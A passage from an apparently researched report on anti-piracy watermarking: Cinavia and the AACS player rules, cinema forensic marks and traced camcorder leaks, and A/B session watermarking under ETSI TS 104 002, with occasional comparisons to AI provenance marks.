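Verance then developed a mark for film soundtracks, which it first called VCMS/AV and later Cinavia. Widescreen Review's *Verance Announces Availability Of Audio Watermark Technology For High-Definition Entertainment Formats* (2007) reported that makers of high-definition disc players could license the detector. Universal said in the announcement that trials had already put tens of millions of marked units into cinemas, home video and promotional releases. Sony Pictures' chief technology officer called the mark the most effective technical means available against films recorded in cinemas.

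*Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* (Angelico, Baggerly and Chiang, 2010) describes how sound engineers add Cinavia while mastering a soundtrack. Unlike a forensic mark, Cinavia cannot show where a camcorder copy came from, but a film can carry both.

Studios use two versions of Cinavia. The cinema mark, officially "No Home Use", is for soundtracks not meant for home playback, including those for unfinished cuts, airlines, cruise ships and military bases. The disc mark, officially "Trusted Source", is for films sold to consumers. It means the sound may appear on an optical disc only if an approved system protects the disc. Blu-ray's main protection is an encryption system called AACS. If a pirate decrypts a film and burns it onto a blank disc, the copy loses the encryption but keeps the mark in its sound. A player that finds the disc mark without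 the protection treats the disc as a copy.

AACS LA, the body that licenses AACS, sets the rules for players in its *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), a contract that manufacturers sign. A device can respond in four ways, each with its own message code.

| Code | Mark found | User's activity | Device's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cinema | Playing | Stops playback |
| 2 | Cinema | Copying | Stops the copy |
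| 3 | Disc | Playing | Mutes the sound for at least 15 seconds |
| 4 | Disc | Copying | Stops the copy |

After code 1, the user can only restart from the beginning. During code 3, the device must disable its un-mute function for that film. The contract also controls the wording of the message, which may not, for example, name AACS, Verance or the studios as responsible for the interruption. A viewer whose film falls silent therefore learns that Cinavia protects it, but not who decided that the player should react.

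### How long a player waits

The player mutes a film only after finding the disc mark repeatedly. For a film of an hour or more, it divides the sound into 200-second intervals and acts when it has found the mark in at least seven out of nine consecutive intervals, which takes about 23 minutes of marked sound. AACS LA also defines a variant with 100-second intervals, which requires the mark in 13 out of 15. For works under an hour, such as television episodes, the intervals are half as long in both variants.

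Waiting protects innocent users from false detections, which DVD engineers feared would make recorders refuse a family's wedding video. If the detector wrongly found the mark in one out of ten intervals of unmarked sound, and the errors were independent, it would reach seven out of nine in only about three half-hours in a million. The rule also tolerates damage to the mark. If re-recording left the mark readable in nine intervals out of ten, the detector would reach seven out of nine about 95% of the time.

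Home videos often pick up sound from a film, and the waiting period allows for this. Cinavia's *How can I use professional content in my own home movies* advises people to use no more than ten minutes of protected sound at a time, with at least ten minutes between uses. The ten-minute limit is just under the shortest wait in the rules, about 11 minutes. It also applies across discs, because the player's count does not necessarily reset when a new video starts. After a muting, Cinavia suggests pausing for 30 seconds and then, to play the video in full, playing another disc for at least ten minutes.

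Cinavia's guidance makes no such allowance for the cinema mark and never permits cinema sound in a home video, however short the excerpt. The contract's definitions include a long wait only when the detector has signs of a related signal, the AACS flag, but cannot confirm it. The player must then find the cinema mark in ten continuous minutes before it stops the film. A home video made near a cinema loudspeaker could therefore stop playing, whereas one made near a television would probably be fine.

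The disc rule can also block legal copies. AACS LA warns that players will refuse some recordings that consumers make with copying technologies listed elsewhere in its rules.

### A cam on a PlayStation 3

In March 2012 the technology site AnandTech tested Cinavia on a PlayStation 3, a games console that also plays Blu-ray discs. The most informative test used a five-minute clip from a cam of *The Wolfman*. The sound was very noisy and had probably come through a microphone. Within a few seconds the console stopped playback and displayed code 1.

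The result is more convincing than many laboratory tests in one respect, because the tester didn't control the recording. A pirate made it in a real cinema, compressed it and put it online, and an ordinary console then read the mark without the original soundtrack. But the test covered only one clip on one device. Cinavia also has an easier task than a forensic mark, since its payload only has to express a few states. DVD-Audio's three bits in 15 seconds would be enough for that, but not for a cinema number and a time.

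AnandTech also played re-encoded copies of two Blu-ray films. *Battlefield LA* went silent after more than 20 minutes, which fits the rule of seven intervals out of nine. *The Losers* went silent within a minute, too soon to fit that rule. The console had probably carried over its count from something it had played earlier, which Cinavia's advice about playing another disc implies can happen. AnandTech added that exact copies trigger the muting too, including owners' backups of discs they have bought.

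The mark has no effect on any other player. Ganesh (2012) pointed out in *Cinavia DRM*, part of the same AnandTech feature, that someone who downloads a cam can watch it on a computer or a $40 media player, neither of which has a detector. Ganesh found only one case of piracy in which Cinavia would be effective, when someone unknowingly buys a counterfeit Blu-ray disc, and the person penalized is then the victim of the fraud.

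Ganesh was campaigning for the right to make personal backups, so the article naturally stresses the burden on honest owners. Its claim about counterfeits is harder to dismiss. Ganesh had followed the Blu-ray industry from its start and had never heard anyone complain about pirated discs. Cinavia might have deterred counterfeiters, but few players could detect it before 2012, so it can hardly explain why such discs were already rare.

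### Circumvention from 2009 to 2014

Verance's older mark for DVD-Audio outlasted the encryption on the same discs. The audio equipment site Audioholics reported that hackers could extract decrypted music from a software player but could not remove the mark, which repeated its identifiers every 15 seconds. The mark survived until July 2009, when a programmer published a free detector and neutraliser for it, along with a description of the method and its embedding parameters. Anyone could now test whether a file still carried the mark, and the secrecy Oppenheim had tried to protect in 2001 was gone. DVD-Audio had never become popular, so the practical damage was small.

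The first attacks on Cinavia evaded detection without removing the watermark. From January 2013, several companies sold software that exploited faults in particular Blu-ray players so that their detectors never triggered. Leaving the mark in the soundtrack preserved the sound quality, but the method worked only on players with those faults, and manufacturers could repair them.

In August 2013 another developer described a way to remove the mark itself. Its software located the marked passages the same way a consumer player does and deleted those parts of the signal, leaving audible gaps that further processing tried to fill. The developer had therefore reproduced Cinavia's detector but could not yet separate the mark cleanly from the surrounding music and speech.

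Early in 2014 hobbyists claimed to have defeated Cinavia with ordinary audio software, by distorting the whole soundtrack more than the mark's designers had allowed for. This made the mark unreadable to the detector, but listeners could easily hear the change. Later that year the sellers of a commercial product promised to remove the mark without a noticeable change in the sound. TechSpot's *clever anti piracy tech cinavia finally gets beaten* accepted the promise and declared Cinavia cracked, though the sellers had a reason to overstate the quality. A reviewer who later tried a rival product suspected that it replaced the marked sound with other audio, and concluded that nobody had yet actually removed Cinavia.

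Cinavia marks only the sound, so replacing the soundtrack with an unmarked one defeats it, however strong the mark. A silent cam given such a soundtrack would play on any device. Cam makers already do something similar when they combine one person's picture with another person's sound.

### Signal, secrecy and coverage

The signal fails when someone can remove the mark and leave a copy that people still want. The SDMI candidates failed this way within three weeks. Cinavia did much better. Four years after its 2010 release, the documented removal methods still left audible damage. A pirate might accept more damage to a camcorder recording, which already sounds bad, than to a copy of a Blu-ray disc. Even so, ordinary bad sound was not enough to hide the mark in AnandTech's noisy clip.

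Keeping the detector secret fails as a defense when outsiders can use or rebuild it. Anyone who owns a player has a detector that gives yes-or-no answers, and attackers can work out a mark by querying it repeatedly. Cinavia slows this attack by taking 23 minutes per answer, so a thousand attempts on the disc mark would take about 16 days of continuous playback. The delay no longer protects the mark once someone has a software version of the detector that answers immediately, as the DVD-Audio program did in 2009. Manufacturers cannot easily prevent this, because the firmware of every compliant player contains the detection method. CDRinfo's *High-Def DVD Hardware Modifications Are Necessary to Implement Upcoming Content Protection Technologies* quotes ABI Research as saying that watermarking algorithms "are not secret".

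A mark can be hard to remove cleanly even after its detector is no longer secret. The developer of August 2013 could detect Cinavia as reliably as a player could, but its software damaged the sound when it removed the mark. An AI provider that publishes a detector for its marks gives up the same secrecy and must rely on whatever protection comes from the strength of the signal and any key that the detector does not contain.

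**Device coverage** fails, without any attack, when people watch on equipment that has no detector. The AACS contract requires Cinavia detection, so the requirement binds only companies that need a licence to play protected discs. Even among Blu-ray players, coverage grew slowly. CDRinfo's *Audio Watermark Licensing Started For Blu-Ray and HD DVD* reported that the first AACS licences, issued on interim terms, left Cinavia out. Players built to those terms could detect it only after an update. Final terms followed in June 2009, and from 1 February 2012 all newly certified players needed a detector. Philips' *What is Cinavia from Verance and how does it work?* gives customers the same date.

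Shops could still sell older models, and manufacturers did not have to add a detector to players they had already sold. Industry insiders told AnandTech that the certification tests would not check for Cinavia for another 8 to 12 months, and they expected new players without it to pass until then. The cost may have discouraged some manufacturers. Ganesh put the licence at between $10,000 and $300,000 a year, depending on how many players a company sold. The studios paid $50 for each marked soundtrack and four cents for each disc.

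Studios tried to extend coverage through other contracts. One clause in Law Insider's *Secure Video Paths Sample Clauses*, a collection of contract wording, obliges an online video service to require detectors in some new devices within two years of the 2012 date. The clause applies only to devices that can also play AACS-protected Blu-ray discs, so it excludes computers without disc drives and cheap boxes that play files from a hard disk. As Ganesh observed, pirates had mostly moved to such files by then, and even street markets in India and China were selling hard disks full of films. TechSpot noted in 2014 that Cinavia had never stopped playback by other means.

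Incomplete coverage is the failure most relevant to AI provenance. A hidden mark in a video has no effect on a website that does not check for it, however well the mark survives re-recording. Provenance marks do have an advantage over Cinavia, because people who wonder whether a video is real want the detector to work, whereas owners of Blu-ray players gain nothing from Cinavia's detector and have good reason to buy a device without one. A platform can also check a video once for all its viewers, whatever equipment they own. This helps only if the platform checks and tells viewers the result, and someone posting a fake may choose a platform that doesn't.

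### Verance's case, and Cinavia in 2025 and 2026

Verance, which now also promotes its marks for AI provenance, still presents Cinavia as a success. As of June 2026, Verance's *Cinavia* describes the mark as a required part of content protection for Blu-ray and for ultra-high-definition films. The company reports that more than 300 million devices have detectors, that over 100 companies use the technology, and that Cinavia protects half of Hollywood's output. It also claims that the mark increases sales by more than 10%, because viewers whose pirate copy stops playing can buy a legal one.

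The deployment figures are plausible, since every manufacturer of licensed players is contractually required to include a detector. But they are cumulative totals, and they do not show how many of the 300 million devices are still in use or how often people play pirate copies on them. The 50 million marked films and television programmes that Verance counts are most likely copies, as there are far fewer titles than that. Verance provides no study or comparison group to support its sales claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a mark that most pirate viewers never encounter, because switching to another player is quicker than going to a shop.

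A more modest claim for Cinavia is easier to defend, which is that it made pirate discs unreliable in ordinary living-room players, and that may have been enough to deter some people. On its support page about the mark, last updated in October 2020, Samsung still gives the example of a Blu-ray player refusing a disc that someone burned from a camcorder recording. Samsung also describes detection as a requirement for all commercial players. The mark inconveniences that person and costs the studio very little. It also inconveniences some honest owners, and a few manufacturers have made their players stricter than the mark requires. Oppo, for example, removed one player's unofficial ability to play whole-disc copies and blamed pressure from studios, according to Ganesh.

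Cinavia is still in use. The 2022 edition of the AACS contract keeps the detection rules as they stood in 2012. In *Cinavia Message Code 1 or Cinavia Message Code 3 appears*, a customer notice updated in July 2025, Sony tells owners that the messages do not indicate a fault in the player and refers people who bought the disc in a shop to the retailer. In 2026 ClearPlay, which sells players that skip scenes viewers may find offensive, was still telling customers that it could not help with muted films because AACS controls the Cinavia software.

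## What traced cinema recordings show

Unlike Cinavia, a forensic mark needs no detector in the viewer's player, but investigators can read it only after a copy has leaked. The best evidence of how forensic marks perform outside the laboratory is therefore the record of traced leaks.

### The British figures

Much of the public record comes from Britain, where two trade bodies, the UK Cinema Association and the Film Distributors' Association, report on people who try to record films. According to Blakeney's *FCPA Rewards 25 Cinema Staff For Protecting Recent Theatrical Releases*, the distributors founded a specialist unit, the Film Content Protection Agency (FCPA), in 2016. The unit trains cinema staff, rewards those who catch someone recording, and investigates leaks with the police.

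| Period | Incidents | Incidents per month | Copies traced to UK cinemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 140 | 12 | 3 |
| 2021 (seven months) | 125 | 18 | at least 5 |
| 2023 | 155 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 105 | 9 | 1 (sound only) |

A piracy incident usually means that cinema staff saw someone recording and stepped in, so most incidents never lead to a leak. In October 2018, investigators traced a leaked film to Birmingham, the first they had traced to a British cinema in three years. Two unrelated leaks from Cornwall followed, according to TorrentFreak's *There Were 140 Piracy 'Incidents' in UK Cinemas Last Year* (2019).

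Because of lockdowns, the 2021 incidents all fell within seven months. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Movie Cammers Plagued UK Cinemas After COVID Shut Them Down* reports that managers handled most incidents by confronting the person and excluding them from the screening, but police arrested five people and cautioned seven more. In 2022 investigators traced a copy of *Spider-Man: No Way Home* to Leeds and copies of at least four films to two cinemas in Liverpool. The Liverpool recordings date from June to August, when unusually good camcorder copies were appearing online. A court convicted a 24-year-old man of fraud and copyright offences the following year.

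After August 2022 the FCPA knew of no leak from a British or Irish cinema until May 2024. TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Movie Cammers Thwarted 104 Times in 2024, Seven Arrested* suggests that some would-be pirates may have lost interest, since incidents fell by about a third between 2023 and 2024. But the number of recorded incidents also depends on how closely staff watch and how often they report, and the published totals are not all comparable. The 2021 total covers cases in which the FCPA was directly involved, while the 2024 total covers recordings that staff disrupted. The distributors called 125 the highest number they had ever reported, although the Cinema Association had already counted 140 for 2018. The FCPA also called the 16 months without a leak to the end of 2023 unprecedented, which seems inconsistent with the three years without one before October 2018.

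International counts are no easier to compare. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents American copyright industries, sends the US government an annual complaint about piracy abroad. The most recent camcording total in its January 2026 complaint is 161 documented incidents from January to October 2024, apparently worldwide (IIPA, 2026). At its 2024 rate, Britain alone would have had about 88 incidents in those ten months, more than half the total, so the two organisations are almost certainly counting different things.

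### From a cinema to a person

A DCI mark identifies the auditorium and the 15-minute period of a recording, but investigators still have to find out who held the camera. In May 2021 they traced two copies of the same new film to two London cinemas six miles apart. One man was responsible for both, and for an earlier case in December 2020. He had filled in and signed one of the contact-tracing forms that British venues collected during the pandemic, and police arrested him in July. Investigators can also use security cameras, online bookings, card payments and a suspect's preference for certain seats. Three more films leaked from London cinemas starting in July 2021, and investigators identified the people responsible but had not located them when the cinemas reported on the year.

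The fullest public account of such an investigation comes from Kerala in India. In May 2024 the producer of *Guruvayoor Ambalanadayil* complained that the film had appeared on torrent sites and Telegram shortly after its premiere. TorrentFreak's *Indian Police Pinpoint Seat of Movie "Camming" Pirate by Analyzing the Film Angle* describes what police did next:

1. The forensic mark showed that someone had recorded the film on 16 May at the Ariesplex cinema in Thiruvananthapuram. The cinema had no security footage, so the investigation stalled.
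2. Investigators used the angle of the picture to work out which seats the recording had probably come from.
3. They compared those seats with ticket sales and found a phone number from outside the region that someone often used to book premieres.
4. The owner of the number had not travelled to Thiruvananthapuram for the premiere and so could not have made the recording. Police kept quiet and waited for the next booking.
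5. When the number booked tickets for another premiere at the same cinema, local police went along and arrested a 33-year-old man soon after he began recording with an iPhone 15 on a small tripod in the cupholder.

The arrest is stronger evidence than most cases offer that the mark was read correctly. Police caught a man recording in the cinema the mark had identified. He was using a ticket they were watching for because of their seat analysis, and he reportedly confessed to other recordings. But the mark could do little alone. The camera angle only narrowed the search to a group of likely seats, and the tickets led police to the person who had booked them, not to the man who was recording.

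A film industry association complained to police in June 2025 that the Telugu film *#Single* had appeared online on its release day, 9 May. By early July, police had arrested a 29-year-old air-conditioning technician. Deccan Herald reports that a preliminary analysis of the forensic mark pointed to a theatre in Hyderabad and led police to him. *Arrest in Hyderabad movie piracy case* (Mann, 2025), which draws on the police press note, says only that the mark suggested a leak from a cinema. Neither account explains how police got from the theatre to the technician, who allegedly booked online and filmed with a phone in his shirt pocket.

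Police accuse him of leaking about 40 films in 18 months. If all 40 copies had carried readable marks and someone had checked them, investigators would have had many chances to notice a pattern long before *#Single*. Perhaps some of the films had no mark, the recordings were too poor to read, nobody ran a detector, or the detector identified a cinema but not a suspect. The published accounts don't establish which of these happened, and each would mean something different for the value of marking.

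The people identified through the marks may also be easy to replace. The man in Thiruvananthapuram told police that others paid him 5,000 rupees, about $60, for each film and told him to use the latest iPhone in a cinema with a good screen and sound. The Hyderabad suspect allegedly received $300 to $400 a film in cryptocurrency after emailing a piracy group to offer his services. In both cases, the organisers stayed away from the cinema, so the mark could not lead directly to them.

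Arrests in November 2026 fit the same pattern. Police in Telangana accused two 19-year-old students of recording films, including *Ramayana*, with their phones at a mall in Kurnool and uploading them for payment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Pirates P0aid Rs.20,000 Per Film in Cryptos* (2026). Two weeks later, police in Mumbai opened a case against unknown people over what appears to be the same film. Kharade (2026) reports in *Mumbai Police Book Unknown Persons For 'Ramayana: Rise Of A Legend' Piracy* that an anti-piracy firm had found 180,000 unauthorised links by 17 November and that the complete film was on two websites on 3 December.

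The Mumbai complaint also alleges that someone cloned the film's digital cinema packages, the encrypted files that distributors send to cinemas. If someone also obtained the keys and decrypted the film outside a media block, the copy would carry no cinema mark.

### Sound from Glasgow, picture from Mexico

The one leak traced to Britain in 2024 was a soundtrack. Investigators found that someone had recorded it in a Glasgow cinema and that pirates had joined it to a picture filmed in Mexico. An English soundtrack makes a cam from a Spanish-speaking country more valuable, and it can be recorded without a view of the screen. The FCPA quickly identified two suspects in Glasgow and was still working on the case with Police Scotland at the start of 2025.

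If the picture alone had carried a mark, investigators would have traced the copy to Mexico and had no reason to look in Scotland, and Britain would have reported a second year without a leak. A mark only in the sound would have led them to Glasgow but not to the Mexican cinema. Whoever combined the two recordings also had to align them, which may have meant trimming the sound or changing its speed, and the sound mark was still readable afterwards.

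The head of the Australian Federation Against Copyright Theft described the same practice more than a decade earlier, saying that release groups might combine a picture from Russia with sound from Australia and that his organisation could trace both (IF Magazine, 2012). In December 2011, the federation and police caught a man recording the soundtrack of a *Mission: Impossible* film at a Sydney drive-in. Drive-ins commonly broadcast their sound to car radios, so a pirate can record it cleanly without a microphone.

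In an earlier case at the same drive-in, investigators bought pirate DVDs in seven countries, from Malaysia to Mexico, and matched them all to recordings made by one 26-year-old man. According to the magazine, marks played a pivotal role.

### Marked awards screeners

A screener is a copy that a studio sends to critics or awards voters. Screeners are easier to trace than cinema recordings, since the studio can give each recipient a different mark and a pirate has no need to film a screen. Grossman recounts in *Screening the Screeners* that the MPAA banned screeners in September 2003 because so many were ending up online. Independent film-makers objected that they needed screeners to compete for awards. In October the MPAA let studios send them to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, but only on videocassette. Each member had to sign a contract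 accepting full responsibility for the tapes, with expulsion as the penalty if one was pirated. Many of the tapes carried a hidden mark that identified the recipient.

Pirated screeners appeared online in January 2004, and the studios traced copies to two Academy members. Prosecutors charged several people, the Academy expelled at least one member, and studios filed civil suits, one of which sought at least $150,000 in damages for each of four films. According to IF Magazine, investigators traced a screener of *The Last Samurai* using Civolution's marking technology. Grossman concluded that marking had worked.

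The contract largely took the place of the seats and ticket records used in a cinema case. The member had accepted responsibility in advance, so the Academy could expel them without proving who had made the copy. An AI provider that writes a customer number into its output would be in a similar position if its terms made customers responsible for whatever their accounts produced.

Visible marks can also help trace a copy, even when they are damaged. In June 2003 an unfinished version of *The Hulk* appeared online two weeks before the film's release. The man who posted it had used software to black out the security tags in the corner, but studio officials reportedly identified the source from what was left of them, according to Byers and colleagues. He had got the tape from a friend, who got it from an employee of an advertising firm. The FBI tracked the man separately through his internet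 provider, and he pleaded guilty to a copyright offence.

Byers and colleagues found visible studio text or marks in only 35 of their 285 samples and suspected that pirates had removed such marks from many of the others. In one sample, somebody had cut out the studio's text but apparently missed a single frame.

### How much the marks explain

These cases show that investigators can read marks from real cams and that the results have helped police find suspects. They are much weaker evidence that marks reduce piracy, because the industry was taking several other measures at the same time. In 2018 the FCPA briefed more than 2,200 staff from 68 British cinemas, offered rewards of up to £1,000 and encouraged staff to check screenings with night-vision devices. In 2024 it held 48 training events. Its quarterly quiz campaigns reach about 3,000 staff. One winner received a cheque for £2,000 (Celluloid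 Junkie, *Anti-Piracy Campaign Sees Record Engagement, Celebrates Winner at UKCA Christmas Gala*, 2024).

Films also reach homes sooner now, so a viewer who can wait a few weeks has less reason to put up with a cam. By 2003, studios had begun to shorten the delay between releases in different countries. Fox opened *X2* in 58 countries at once that year to reduce demand for pirate copies abroad.

The marks can't explain why the British figures rose and fell, because digital cinemas had them throughout. The number of traced copies went from none to three, then to at least five, and back to none. A few prolific individuals could cause swings that large. One man made at least three of the London recordings, and the convictions suggest that one man was behind the Liverpool series. If so, marks may help most by exposing repeat offenders. The Liverpool evidence for that is ambiguous, because the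 good cams stopped in mid-August 2022 and police did not announce an arrest until October.

A count of zero British leaks means only that investigators traced no copy to a British cinema. A cam with an unreadable mark would not appear in the count. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators cannot read the marks in half of all cams. In a year with two British leaks, there would be a one-in-four chance that they traced neither and reported zero. Investigators can probably narrow the search when a cam has English sound, but many countries show films in English.

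The public evidence doesn't include a failure rate. Outsiders could calculate one only if the studios published how many camcorder copies they examined, how many had a readable mark in the picture, and how many had one in the sound. The studios would also have to separate copies of unmarked showings from copies whose marks did not survive. They and their suppliers presumably have most of these numbers. Press reports can't supply them, because a failed reading leads to no arrest for reporters to cover.

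Publicized cases also tend to leave out tracing errors. A misread location number could send investigators to the wrong cinema, but they would probably drop the case when the playback log did not match, and newspapers would be unlikely to report it.

This accounting leaves out a benefit of secrecy, which is that pirates who don't know the failure rate may overestimate the risk. The Indian recordists apparently accepted the risk for modest pay, but the arrest figures would not include people the marks deterred.

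### Where pirated films come from

A cinema watermark can only help with copies made in cinemas, and the film industry and outside researchers have disagreed about how common these copies are. The industry has long claimed that about 90% of pirated films began as camcorder recordings. Byers and colleagues, most of whom worked at AT&T, attributed 77% of their samples to insiders.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "insider". Byers and colleagues applied it to everyone involved in making or distributing a film except the final customer. That includes critics, awards voters, DVD factory workers, shop assistants and projectionists, many of whom have never worked for a studio. They counted a copy as an insider leak if it met any one of these conditions:

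- It appeared before the film opened in cinemas.
- It contained signs of unfinished editing, such as frequent microphones in shot.
- It had visible studio text or marks.
- It combined a well-filmed picture with sound taken directly from the equipment, and appeared before the DVD.
- It plainly came from a DVD or videocassette that was not yet officially on sale.

Everything else counted as an outsider's copy or as unknown. The last condition mattered most, because 223 of the 285 samples were of DVD quality and appeared on average 62 days before the disc's release. Some may have come from customers whose local shop sold discs early, so the 77% could be too high. It could also be too low if pirates had removed the studio's text from other copies.

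The two figures also measure different things. The industry's claim is about how a film first leaked, while Byers and colleagues counted every version in their sample, and a film could have both an early cam and a later DVD copy. As a rough test, even if each of their 46 filmed samples came from a different film, only 25% of the 183 films they found online would have had a cam among the samples, far below the industry's 90%.

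The file-sharing index behind the study dropped most poor copies, though, so the true number of cams could be much higher. For example, its volunteers had deleted a cam of *Finding Nemo* before the study began. The MPAA's head of anti-piracy told the press that between May 2002 and March 2003, people had filmed 28 movies at previews and circulated them before their American release. Over a longer period, Byers and colleagues found only seven films of any kind in the index before their release. They had excluded films that opened abroad first, which may explain part of the difference. Under their first condition, all 28 would also have counted as insider leaks, including any filmed by a member of the public with a free preview ticket.

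In a July 2003 draft of the study, the insider share was higher, at 87% of 318 samples. By publication, Byers and colleagues had dropped more films, and the number of samples attributed to outsiders or unknown sources had risen from 42 to 65. The published 77% is therefore the figure to use, but it is more than twenty years old and describes a market in which discs were the main source of good copies.

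The industry's own numbers have also clashed. In *MPAA Says NYC Source of 40 Percent of Camcording*, published in May 2007, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist concluded that they "simply don't add up". The studios had spent months blaming Canada for up to 50% of camcorder piracy and were now blaming New York for more than 40%. Together these figures would leave about a tenth for the rest of the world, yet the head of the American cinema owners' association had said that cams came from 15 different states the year before.

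Both claims could be true if they covered different studios' films or different months, since "up to 50%" may describe one unusually bad period. But a reader would need to know what each percentage was a share of. If the studios calculated them from forensic marks, they are shares of the cams whose marks investigators could read. A country whose cinemas used a more durable mark would then look like a bigger source of piracy than it was.

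## Session marks in streaming and live broadcast

A cinema mark leads investigators to an auditorium, but they still have to use seats, tickets or security cameras to find the person who recorded the film. A streaming service already has a name and payment details for each account. If it gives every viewer a differently marked copy, a single reading of the mark in a pirate stream can identify the account it came from.

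Services want such marks because encryption can't stop a subscriber from filming the television or recording the signal on its HDMI cable. In *Integrating Forensic Watermarking into Adaptive Streaming Workflow*, Giladi of the American cable company Comcast rejects the two obvious solutions. Encoding a separate copy for every viewing session would take far too much computing and storage. Marking the picture inside the player scales well, but the service would have to support a constantly changing mix of phones, laptops and televisions, some of which lack the necessary hardware.

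### Two versions of every segment

Streaming services cut a video into segments, short files that the player downloads one after another. In A/B watermarking, the service prepares two versions of each segment that look the same but carry different marks, A for 0 and B for 1. Each session gets a binary identifier, and a server picks the versions that match it. A session whose identifier begins 0110 receives A, B, B, A as its first four segments.

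Two versions of each segment are enough for any audience, because 32 segments allow about 4.3 billion different sequences. Preparing both versions at most doubles encoding and storage, however many people watch. Giladi describes a variant that reduces this overhead by making two versions of only some segments, perhaps 20%.

If each six-second segment carries one bit, a 32-bit identifier takes 192 seconds of video, a little over three minutes. If only 20% of the segments carry a bit, it takes 16 minutes.

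These times assume that the detector reads every bit correctly. If re-recording made it misread one bit in ten, it would get all 32 right only about 3% of the time. If the service records five repetitions of the identifier and takes the majority value for each bit, the chance of a perfect reading rises to about 76%, but the recording then lasts 16 minutes. An error-correcting code would need fewer extra segments than plain repetition, but it would still need some.

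A shorter identifier is quicker to read. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013), in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*, note that about log₂ n segments are enough to find one pirate among n users. For a million viewers that is 20 segments, or two minutes. However, Giladi warns that with short identifiers the service must keep close track of which ones are in use. A standard 128-bit random identifier avoids this but takes almost 13 minutes to read. Giladi's compromise is to put the film's number into both versions of every segment, so the A/B sequence only has to identify the viewer.

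Services appear to use pattern lengths that vary widely. A February 2023 draft standard from DASH-IF, an industry forum for streaming technology, has examples with patterns of 124 and 2,048 bits. At six seconds a bit, these would take about 12 minutes and 3.4 hours to play.

An eight-second AI-generated clip is barely longer than one segment, so this method could write only one bit in it. An AI provider does not need the method, since it generates each clip separately and can write a different payload into each.

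### Reading a mark during a match

A 90-minute football match contains 900 six-second segments, enough to repeat a 32-bit identifier 28 times at one bit per segment. A film studio can spend weeks analyzing a cam, but a broadcaster wants to stop a pirate stream while the match is still on. It has to find the stream, record several minutes of it, read the mark and cut off the account.

The pirate can then switch to another account. If the whole cycle takes ten minutes, nine accounts can cover the match. The mark therefore raises the pirate's costs and interrupts the audience, and the size of both effects depends mostly on the speed of the cycle. The cycle takes at least about three minutes, the time needed to read the identifier.

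Two-second segments would cut the reading time to 64 seconds, but each bit would have a third as many frames. Because detection improves with the square root of the amount of signal, each bit's margin over the noise would fall to 58% of its value with six-second segments. The cinema specification allows 8.6 seconds per bit, so an otherwise identical session mark would have about 84% of the cinema mark's margin with six-second segments and 48% with two-second ones. The Japanese test that read 35 bits from five minutes of filmed video is therefore relevant to six-second segments, but it is weaker evidence for shorter ones.

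If the service keeps both versions of every segment, it has an advantage over a blind detector. It can subtract the picture from a captured segment, and it only has to decide which of the two versions the segment resembles more.

Advertising breaks slow the process. Many services replace the advertisements in a live stream with ones chosen for each viewer. These come from servers that don't apply the mark, so an investigator who records during a break gets little or nothing to read.

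### Marking on the server or in the player

Satellite and terrestrial broadcasters send the same signal to everyone, so only the receiver can make each copy different. Traditionally the operator's set-top box did this by adding a mark just before the picture reached the screen. This was reasonable when the operator supplied the box and controlled its hardware.

*Forensic Watermarking for UHD Video* (Doërr and Durand, 2015), a Technicolor presentation, describes marking in hardware as secure but costly, and marking in software as insecure. A pirate who bypasses the marking step gets an unmarked copy. The presentation compares this to how pirates bypassed the copy-control marks on Blu-ray players.

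A server can apply the mark where the subscriber can't reach. The player may still have a role, and *DASH-IF Forensic A/B Watermarking*, the finished version of the 2023 draft, distinguishes three arrangements. In server-driven marking, the player only passes a token from one server to another. In client-driven marking, the player requests its own sequence of versions. In client-side marking, the player alters the picture itself.

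Server marking is vulnerable if the files have predictable names, such as segment_0042A and segment_0043B, because a subscriber can request the other version by changing a letter. By choosing between A and B for each segment, the subscriber can write any identifier into a pirate copy, including another subscriber's. Giladi proposes giving the files random names. Having the server choose the version after the request arrives is safer still, because the player then never handles the names.

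How easily a pirate can remove the mark also depends on how the service makes the two versions. Some systems take compressed video and alter only the frames that no other frame depends on, because this is quick and takes little computation. A pirate can remove the mark completely by deleting those frames, which in a common arrangement halves the frame rate but leaves video people will still watch. With some forms of encryption, the pirate can do this without decrypting the video. A service can avoid the problem by marking the picture before compression, but it then has to build the marking step into its encoder.

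### What the studios asked for

MovieLabs, a research company that the big Hollywood studios founded, published its first specification for protecting ultra-high-definition films in September 2013. The Register's *Hollywood* (2013) reported that MovieLabs described the rules as recommendations, but that distributors would have to follow them to get studio approval for 4K video.

One clause requires the system to be able to mark video at the server, in the player or both. The mark must be robust against corruption, and its insertion must be guaranteed "even if the device and its secrets are compromised". The last condition is hard to meet in a software player, because anyone who has taken over the device can interfere with its software, but marking at the server avoids this problem.

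The clause is much less detailed than the cinema specification. It sets no payload, no length of recording and no list of processing that the mark has to survive. MovieLabs (2018) lists the testing of forensic marks among the three main subjects of the later version 1.2. MovieLabs' *Enhanced Content Protection for Distribution* describes the current version, 1.4, which dates from August 2024 and adds security practices for service operators. MovieLabs also reports there that industry partners have widely implemented the specification, but gives no figures.

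### How ETSI TS 104 002 works

A/B marking involves several companies, because one may supply the encoder, another the mark and a third the network that delivers the video. In June 2023 DASH-IF finished a common design for connecting them. The European standards body ETSI published it on 28 August as TS 104 002, according to DASH-IF (2023). ETSI's *DASH-IF Forensic A/B Watermarking* (2023) covers only server-driven marking, which works like this:

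1. The encoder makes versions A and B of each segment and attaches a number showing which bit of the pattern the segment carries.
2. The player collects a signed token. It contains either the viewer's pattern or data from which the mark supplier's software can calculate the pattern.
3. The player sends the token with every request for a segment.
4. A server near the viewer checks the token, looks up the bit for that segment and sends A or B. It refuses requests that have no token.

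The player needs no marking software, so the method works on almost any device that can pass on the token. An operator can switch the marking on for a premium match and off for the rest of the day. It can also turn the marking off in an emergency, such as when the encoder stops producing version B. The operator then sends everyone version A so that viewers don't see a black screen at every B segment, but investigators can't trace recordings from that period.

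Replacing advertisements can also break the chain. The software that inserts them rewrites the addresses of the video segments, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that this rewriting may discard the token.

The ETSI standard does not specify how to embed the mark in the picture, how to detect it or how to cut off a pirate, so two services could follow it exactly and use marks of very different strength. DASH-IF has since extended the standard towards the encoder, and in December 2024 it released a matching interface for public comment (DASH-IF, 2024). That interface also covers how the systems connect, not how durable the mark is.

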